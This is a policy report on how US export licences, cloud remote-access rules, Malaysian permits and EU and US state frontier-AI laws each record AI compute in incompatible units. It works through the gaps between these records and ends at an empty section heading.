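# Fragmented government registries for AI compute licences and cloud allocations

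## What counts as a compute licence or allocation, and which bodies record them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether they own the machines or rent time on them. For the largest models it comes from specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Governments care who has these chips because they want to keep them from military rivals, learn about potentially dangerous models, keep the electricity supply stable, and give university researchers computing power that universities can't afford. A different office usually handles each of these aims and keeps its own records. No government appears to run a single register that covers all of these records.

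Compute is easier to record than most inputs to an AI system. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge University gives four reasons in its summary of a 19-author report: large-scale compute is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it) and quantifiable, and several steps in its supply chain have fewer than three suppliers. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree.

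### Licences, permits, allocations and notifications

An authorisation is any official permission to obtain, use or supply compute, including licences, permits and allocations. Notifications are not authorisations, although the paperwork can look much the same.

A licence lifts a legal bar on a particular act. The main AI example is the export licence that a seller needs from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, before it ships an advanced AI chip to China. Since November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers have also needed one for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

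Governments can approve far more chips for export than have shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped as of that month. Anyone who estimated China's chip stock from licence records that May would have overcounted by that full number.

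Local or regional authorities issue permits for specific sites, approving the building, emissions or water use before an operator can build a data centre or run generators beside one. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department in Tennessee gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an air permit for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. Such a permit covers turbines and pollutants, and a county health department has no reason to count the chips on site.

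An allocation is a share of a limited quantity, so one recipient's grant leaves less for everyone else. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to write the resource into law, cleared the House science committee 29–0 in June 2026 (Mondaq, 2026).

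Some licences are partly allocations. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter seeking to sell certain AI chips to China has to show, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers receive for use in the United States. Each licence therefore counts towards a shared limit, so somebody has to track total shipments.

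A notification informs an authority of an activity without asking for permission. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computation must notify the European Commission, but it can keep training while officials read the notice. BIS uses both licences and notifications, sometimes for the same kind of shipment. Its November rule required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted recipients with US headquarters in exchange for reports, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. (Katten says the recipient must report, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must.) BIS can therefore record one shipment to Malaysia as a licence and an identical one as a report,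 depending on where the recipient has its headquarters.

A notification can also be a first step towards a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that developers first tell the government about planned large training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launch operators already do.

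### Chips, TPP, FLOP, megawatts and hours

The obvious unit is the chip, and it's a poor one, because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one. BIS therefore uses total processing performance, or TPP. Take a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length, in bits, of the numbers in those operations. (The regulations count multiply-accumulate steps and double them, which comes to the same thing.) Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip since 2022, manages about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, or 16,000 in round figures. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast and the product stays the same, which is the point of including the bit length. The strictest export class begins at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence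 and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so a single H100 is more than three times over the line. (Less powerful chips can also fall into the class if they pack enough performance into a small area.)

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. At 16,000 each, 750 H100s total 12 million, the threshold in BIS's November rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives the same chip count for the H100 and its successor, the H200. With the less rounded TPP figure per H100, the threshold is about 760 chips.

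Grid operators and utilities want to know a cluster's power demand in megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 750 of them need about half a megawatt for the chips alone. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 94 servers needed to hold them draw up to 0.96 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to a little over one megawatt, or roughly 1,400 watts per chip. That ratio won't hold for long. Belfield's projection for 2030 has tens of millions of H100-equivalents running on 5 gigawatts, at most 500 watts each, presumably because he expected later chips to do more work per watt.

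FLOP (floating-point operations) measures computation done, while TPP measures the capacity to do it. AI regulators use FLOP to describe the size of a training run, and Belfield treats 10^26 FLOP as having become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny by 2024. The 750-chip cluster, at its theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, performs about 7.4 × 10^17 operations a second. It would need more than four years to reach 10^26 at that rate, and nearly eleven at 40 per cent of it. So a cluster big enough to need a BIS licence may never complete a training run that meets a 10^26 threshold. Conversely, a developer could exceed the threshold without needing a licence by splitting a very large run across several sites with no restricted customer at any of them.

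Public research programmes allocate computing time in chip-hours (one chip for one hour) or node-hours (one server for one hour). Running the 750 chips for a year uses about 6.6 million chip-hours. An hour on an H100 and an hour on a chip half as fast both count as one chip-hour, so totals across programmes are meaningful only if the records also name the hardware.

Every conversion here needs a fact that the original record may not hold. An official needs to know the chip model to convert megawatts to TPP. Converting TPP to FLOP requires the length of the run and the utilisation, which usually only the operator knows.

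### The main record-keepers

| Record-keeper | What it records | Unit | Who may see it | Permission or information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (United States) | Export licence applications and decisions; some shipment reports | Chips, TPP, dollar value | BIS and the departments that review applications; congressional committees on request | Permission, with some reports |
| European Commission's AI Office | Notices of general-purpose models above a training threshold | FLOP | Commission staff; a public list of the models | Information |
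| California Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents at developers of very large models | FLOP (decides who must report) | Office staff; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Information |
| Utilities and grid operators | Requests to connect data centres and other large loads | Megawatts | The operator; the public often gets only totals | Permission (a connection agreement) |
| Local planning and environmental authorities | Building, air and water permits | Floor area, generator capacity, emissions | Mostly public | Permission |
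| Public research funders, such as the NSF | Awards of computing time | Chip-hours, node-hours, cloud credits | Staff and reviewers; usually a public list of awards | Permission (an allocation) |

BIS holds the most detailed data on chips and is the most closed of the six. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes licence applications confidential, with an exception for Congress. The 880,000-chip figure became public when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records on 19 November 2026. BIS records exports, so a chip that an American company buys and installs in Ohio will normally not appear in its licence files.

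Very few records combine two of the units, though Malaysia may soon have one that does. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. A ministry with both figures could at least notice a site that draws far more electricity than its declared chips would need.

The bodies in the table that give permission deal with hardware, electricity, buildings or research time, while the two that deal with AI models only receive information.

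### No American licence for training a model

The United States has no licence for training an AI model. Donald Trump signed the most recent presidential order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities and has no compute threshold. They may then give agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models.

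That clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The letter concerned access to finished models, and Anthropic needed no licence to train them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement within weeks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision to impose it had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according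 to S&P Global (2026). BIS's November rule also deleted the export classification for model weights, the numbers that training produces. That classification dated from a January 2025 rule that the government never enforced.

Several members of Congress want more than this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill of 10 November 2026 that would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. The FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*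 (2026). This power is not a licensing requirement. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies themselves through federal charters modelled on those of national banks, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The most recent federal step was a meeting on 3 December between officials and six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not require anyone to apply for anything.

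### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has standard definitions for the ways in which agencies get in each other's way. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for analysts and policymakers, they run as follows:

- Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and there is room to serve that need better.
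- Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, do similar things to reach them, or aim at similar beneficiaries.
- Duplication means that two or more of them do the same things, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries.

GAO puts all three on one continuum, because the first two can be early signs of the third.

Compute in the United States clearly meets GAO's first definition. GAO wrote its definitions for federal agencies but says analysts can adapt the guide to state programmes. The best candidates for overlap are the state laws on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. California, New York and Illinois all use thresholds of computing power to decide which models they cover, according to Mondaq, and they will mostly be overseeing the same few companies. Duplication could plausibly occur if two public programmes each gave the same team computing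 time for the same project.

GAO's terms describe programmes, so individual grants need narrower ones. Duplicate authorisations are two or more grants that meet the same need, or count against the same limit, but that nobody counts together. A single agency can issue them, for example by licensing chips to two subsidiaries without noticing that they share a parent company. A conflicting authorisation is a grant by one body that contradicts another body's refusal, restriction or listing, such as a chip licence for a company that a different department has named as a military supplier.

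GAO says it may be appropriate or beneficial for several agencies to work in one area when the problem is complex or large, so not every split between agencies is a defect. With compute, one reason for the split is that the agencies have different mandates. BIS exists to protect national security, a grid operator to keep the electricity supply reliable and the NSF to fund good science. An office with all three jobs would have to trade them off internally, out of public view. The work also requires different expertise, since judging whether a substation can carry another 300 megawatts has almost nothing in common with judging whether a Singapore distributor is a front. The 19-author report that the Leverhulme Centre summarised also warned that badly designed compute governance could threaten privacy or concentrate power, and a single office with every record would be an obvious place for both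 to happen.

Secrecy is the hardest of these to weigh because it protects legitimate interests but also hides mistakes. Exporters give BIS customer names and order sizes on the understanding that competitors won't see them, while research funders publish their awards so that taxpayers and rival applicants can check them. A single database with one access rule would either expose the exporters' data or hide the award list from the public. Separate access rules for each field would avoid this, but would recreate much of the original separation inside the new system.

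## Export licences for AI chips and for computing rented abroad

BIS's licence files are the nearest thing the United States has to a registry of advanced AI chips, although BIS uses them to decide on exports, not to count hardware. Their contents depend on which sales need a licence, and BIS changed that more than once in 2026. Its November rule went furthest by covering computing power that customers rent from data centres abroad, even though the chips may never move.

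### One application, from exporter to customs

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese internet company. The seller first classifies the goods under the export regulations, as 3A090 for bare chips or 4A090 for servers containing them. It then applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, naming the buyer, any intermediaries, the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and the end users, and giving the quantity, value and intended use. BIS estimates that this paperwork takes 29.7 minutes in its January 2026 rule on H200s, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

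BIS seldom decides such a case alone. Executive Order 12981, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. BIS has nine days to refer a case to them, and each then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses its deadline counts as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president. The whole process has a 90-day limit, which excludes some delays, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

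An applicant can follow its own case in SNAP-R but can't see which department objected. The reviewers work in USXPORTS, a case-management system that the Defense Department hosts, and their recommendations stay inside the government. BIS makes some decisions without this process, as it did with the June letter restricting Anthropic's models.

If BIS approves the sale, the licence names the parties and sets a quantity, a value and an expiry date, normally four years after issue. It can also carry conditions, such as delivery reports or a ban on resale. Because licence files are confidential by law, a bank or a utility dealing with the same buyer can't look up these details.

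When the chips ship, the exporter or its freight forwarder files a second record in the Automated Export System (AES). Customs and Border Protection runs AES, and the Census Bureau compiles trade statistics from it. The filing gives the licence number, classification, quantity, value and consignee, but has no field for TPP or for the people who will use the chips remotely. BIS's enforcement agents can consult these filings, but other exporters and the public can't. Exporters also have to keep their paperwork for five years.

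Approvals and deliveries are therefore recorded in different systems, under different departments. An official who read only AES in May 2026 would have found no record of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had already approved for China. Sales that need no licence, such as an H200 sold to a German university, generate a customs filing and an invoice but no record in SNAP-R.

### The January 2026 rule on H200s for China

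Until January, BIS reviewed applications to send H200s to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. The January rule replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, is so close to both limits that BIS presumably set them to include it.

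An exporter gets the gentler review only if it certifies, with supporting data, that it meets a long list of conditions:

- It must tell BIS how many units of the product it has shipped to American customers, and show that exports won't delay their orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- It must show that the product stays within the cap of half of American shipments, which counts total TPP from the product's American launch to the date of the application.
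- The chips may not go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and no such user may have remote access to them.
- The recipient must describe its physical security and how it vets its own customers.
- BIS must receive a list of intended cloud customers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
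- An independent American laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory confirms that the chips perform as the application describes, and the exporter then files the laboratory's certificate in SNAP-R. The laboratory may test a sample it chooses from each batch. It must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

The rule covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China have to enter the United States, pass the test and leave again. Exporting them from the United States creates an AES filing, which a direct shipment from Taiwan to China would not, and this makes the chips easier to count.

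The 50 per cent cap is the weakest part of the record. Applicants supply the figures, but an applicant other than Nvidia has no obvious way of knowing how many H200s other companies have exported. If American customers have received a million H200s, for example, the cap allows 500,000 for China. Two exporters could each apply for 300,000 before any have shipped. Each application would comply on its own figures, but together they would exceed the cap by 100,000. BIS receives both applications and could add them up, and the rule provides for BIS to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certification. However, the rule doesn't require BIS to publish a running total, so exporters can't check how much room remains.

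The rule also treated a Chinese company's foreign branches more harshly than its head office. An H200 for a buyer in Shanghai could get case-by-case review, while the same chip for that buyer's Singapore subsidiary faced a presumption of denial. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, the November rule extends case-by-case review to entities headquartered in China, which would remove the difference if the summary is accurate.

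BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year, few enough for an official to count by hand.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could often rent them. BIS's 2023 rules restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered a data centre in a third country that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, as operators built data centres there to serve China.

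BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS is still taking comments. It took effect on 19 November, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, and comments close on 19 January 2027. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a summary from 3 December, mentions no amendment.

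Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the chips will go to such a data centre.

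The count covers one data centre or several linked ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that sites are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If an operator rents 500 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore to one Chinese company, the two groups come to 8 million and 6.4 million TPP, at about 16,000 TPP per chip. Neither group needs a licence alone, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.4 million and the operator needs one. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent the two groups, it is unclear whether the operator needs a licence, because the firm says the rule doesn't settle whether operators must add separate restricted customers together. If they must, an operator with many small Chinese customers could be far above the threshold even though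 each customer is far below it.

The threshold measures capacity, so the length of the rental doesn't matter. A restricted company that rents 1,000 H200s for a week exceeds it with 168,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 for three years stays under it with 18 million, more than a hundred times as much computing. BIS's records will therefore poorly reflect how much work restricted companies have done on American chips.

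A chip can leave the United States legally and need a licence later. If its use changes from a permitted one to a restricted one, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", a category already in the export regulations, even if the chip stays in its rack. Whoever holds the chip then needs the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that exporters that ship without a licence must, in many cases, warn recipients about the later licence requirement.

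Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that an operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Because the ordinary review process can also take 90 days, an operator that spent two weeks working out whether the rule applied to it can't count on a decision in time. The rule doesn't define a significant volume, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP.

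An exporter has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use. The checks also extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a customer in an unrestricted country can trigger the licence requirement by training models for a Chinese company, helping to train them, or providing models to one.

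The only exemption covers computing used solely by commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts in online shops and on social media. It doesn't extend to systems that generate text, images or software, and the exporter must file a report with BIS to use it.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. In deciding, BIS considers how well the country's export controls work and how much it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement under a July 2026 rule, with a presumption of approval for the licences it still needs.

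Monthly reports replace this licence when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A&O Shearman, WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster agree that the exporter or supplier must file them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must include: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the detailed export classification, the product name and stock code, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the transaction date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so an exporter that shipped on Monday 30 November had until Tuesday 1 December to report it.

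These reports would make good entries in a chip registry, better in some ways than licence applications, because they describe shipments that took place. They give both a product's TPP and its owner's ultimate parent, which no customs filing does, but they lack a serial number for each chip. If an American cloud company in Malaysia reports 5,000 H200s in December and applies in June for a licence to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese customer, BIS can't tell from the report which chips the application concerns, or whether they were in the December shipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require ways of verifying where exported chips are.

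### Who holds the new records

Much of the information the November rule requires will reach BIS only if BIS asks for it. The table lists the new records alongside the two older ones.

| Record | Who makes it | Where it sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application and decision | Exporter, or a data centre operator changing its use of chips | SNAP-R, with the review in USXPORTS | BIS and the reviewing departments; the applicant sees its own filing and the result |
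| Export filing | Exporter or freight forwarder | AES | Customs, the Census Bureau and BIS enforcement |
| Monthly report for the five countries | Exporter or supplier | BIS | BIS |
| Recommender-system report | Exporter | BIS | BIS |
| Customer checks | Data centre operator, which passes information to the exporter | Company files | BIS on request |
| Warning about later restricted use | Exporter | Exporter's and recipient's files | The two companies; BIS on request |
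| Total TPP available to restricted companies | Data centre operator | Operator's files | The operator; BIS in a licence application or investigation |

This differs from what BIS arranged in January for H200s going to China, where the exporter must name the intended cloud customers in its application to BIS. For chips going to a data centre in a country such as Japan, the exporter only has to satisfy itself and keep the evidence. BIS will probably know more about who rents American chips in Shenzhen, where it licenses them, than in Osaka, where the operator screens customers against the threshold.

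BIS has some reason to leave customer records with companies. A large cloud provider may have thousands of customers that come and go every day, and BIS would struggle to keep a copy of the records up to date, let alone check it. But under this arrangement, two exporters supplying the same data centre can each receive a different account of its customers without seeing the other's, and an official could compare the two only by demanding both.

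### Whether BIS may license a service

The legal basis for some of these records is in doubt. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. Renting out computing time is a service, and for years BIS treated it as outside the regulations. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

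BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale took this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and concluded that BIS's authority for all parts of the rule is unclear.

BIS's best reply is that the rule regulates the chips. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, and a data centre that starts serving a Chinese military contractor has plausibly changed the end use of its hardware. BIS has long licensed other goods according to what the buyer does with them. This argument works well for new shipments, which are plainly exports. It is harder to apply to a data centre that imported its chips years ago and signs a new customer, since every change of tenant would then be a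 potential export. The 90-day window is the part most open to challenge because, as WilmerHale point out, the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition a licence obtained in that window would lift.

BIS also claims that much of this was already illegal. It says the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country has always covered a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It adds that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments significant but contestable. Companies had at least some earlier notice that the 2023 control remained in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance of 31 May confirming that the control applied to restricted companies'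 subsidiaries wherever they operated. But guidance about subsidiaries that buy chips doesn't settle much about unrelated companies that rent them.

Courts may be slow to resolve this. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, which leaves challengers with narrower arguments, such as claiming that BIS acted wholly outside its powers. A company could also raise the point when defending itself against a penalty, but it would have to risk one first.

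BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury does not regularly review chip licences, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

If a court struck down the control on later changes of use, the ordinary chip licences and the monthly reports for the five countries would probably survive, since both concern physical exports. BIS would lose the applications from operators whose chips are already in place, which would show who is renting the chips.

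### The AI Diffusion Rule's caps

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of compute by rationing it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), its main step was a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Close allies had broad exemptions, arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out, and the countries in between, which were most of the world, got quotas.

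The default quota was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data centre companies that met security standards could apply for larger amounts of their own. Under a separate allowance for small buyers, sellers could supply one recipient with up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Enforcing the two limits required separate running totals, one for each country and one for each small buyer. Sales that counted towards a country's quota needed a licence, so only BIS had a complete list of them and could have kept the national total. The limit for small buyers was harder to police. A company might buy 1,000 H100s from one server maker in March and 1,000 from another in September. Neither seller would know about the other's sale, and BIS would have no licence application for either. The buyer's total could come only from the buyer itself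 or from reports that BIS collected from every seller and matched to that buyer.

Small orders didn't count towards the national quota. Thirty companies in one country, each buying its full yearly allowance, could have imported 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the country's three-year quota, and the official total would still have been zero. The companies would have had to be separate, not subsidiaries of one parent, which again is hard for a single seller to check.

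The counting was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The quotas stayed in the regulations, unused, for eighteen months until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded them. The most similar measure still in force is the January 2026 cap on H200s for China, which limits exports to a share of American sales, not a fixed amount. The November rule lets restricted companies rent up to 12 million TPP from a data centre before someone needs a licence. WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance was more than twice as large, but that allowance applied to purchases by a single recipient, not to rentals.

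### Malaysia's records of the same chips

The country that receives the chips can count them too. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American AI chips through the country needed a permit under its Strategic Trade Act and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Those permits record only chips that leave, but the planned disclosure by data centres that The Vanguard USA reported would add those that arrive.

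With both in place, Malaysian officials could subtract the number of chips that left with a permit from the number that arrived, then compare the remainder with electricity bills. At the 1,400 watts per H100 calculated in section 1, a data centre running 10,000 of them at full load draws about 14 megawatts. If a data centre has declared 10,000 but drawn only 4 megawatts for months, some of the chips may be idle or still in their boxes, or they may have been sent to China. BIS can't make this comparison because its records don't cover what happens after delivery unless someone reports a change.

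The United States would hold its own records of the same shipment, consisting of a customs filing and either a licence or a monthly report, depending on where the recipient is headquartered. The totals may not match even if everyone reports honestly. A shipment can leave America in December and arrive in January, or the American filing may name a distributor in Singapore as the consignee while a Malaysian data centre declares the import. Ordinary customs declarations do little to resolve these differences because their tariff codes put AI servers under the same broad heading as office computers.

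The November rule gives Malaysia a reason to share the information it collects, because BIS considers a country's cooperation on enforcement when it reviews licences for chips going there. It also gives Malaysian data centres a reason to be careful about what they declare, because a declaration to the Malaysian government that doesn't match an exporter's report to BIS could become evidence against the exporter, the data centre or both.

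## Notices of large training runs and registries of frontier developers

BIS records exports, so a developer that buys its chips and trains on them in the United States may never appear in BIS's files, however large the model. Governments learn about such a model, if at all, through the AI developer laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. These laws rely on computation thresholds, but neither California nor New York requires a developer to report how much computation it used.

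### What the European Commission receives

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", roughly the potential to do harm across the whole EU market, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission, whose AI Office handles these models, within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of the developer knowing that it will. Developers have to reserve machines well before a run of that size, so they normally know in advance, and the AI Office can be notified before the model exists.

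The notice must include evidence that the model meets the threshold. In the same filing, a developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to count, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. It must publish an up-to-date list of the models it designates, without revealing trade secrets.

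The AI Office can ask for more. Annex XI of the act lists the technical documentation that developers must keep ready, including the computation used, the training time and the energy consumed. With those figures an official could compare a training run with an electricity record. Suppose the documentation gives 88 days and 296 gigawatt-hours. The average draw is then 140 megawatts, which at section 1's 1,400 watts per H100 means about 100,000 chips. (A developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the computation, in which case the comparison checks nothing.)

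### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. It does not create a registry or require notice of training runs. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

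New York copied much of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, which developers publish themselves. Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

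New York adds a registry, run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* gave November as the start of registration, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January.

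Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to file a statement giving every name it trades under, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is private, it must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the past five years. A public company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its contents change or a model changes hands. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, DIGIT publishes the list of filers without their contact details and can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

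The statement doesn't have to mention any models, chips or data centres, so this is a registry of companies. Its list of owners might interest BIS more than it interests people studying training runs, because BIS's licence rules depend on a company's ultimate parent.

Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement and payment of its share of DIGIT's costs. The section includes no step at which DIGIT approves or refuses a developer, although the requirement can look like a licence. A company that files a true and complete statement and pays its share complies with the law.

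The act exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing to the state's research institutions. If a university team used Empire AI's machines for a run above 10^26 operations, the allocation would be recorded, but DIGIT would have no record of the run.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes the law's requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits of safety compliance added. The audits begin in 2028.

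### Filings for two training runs

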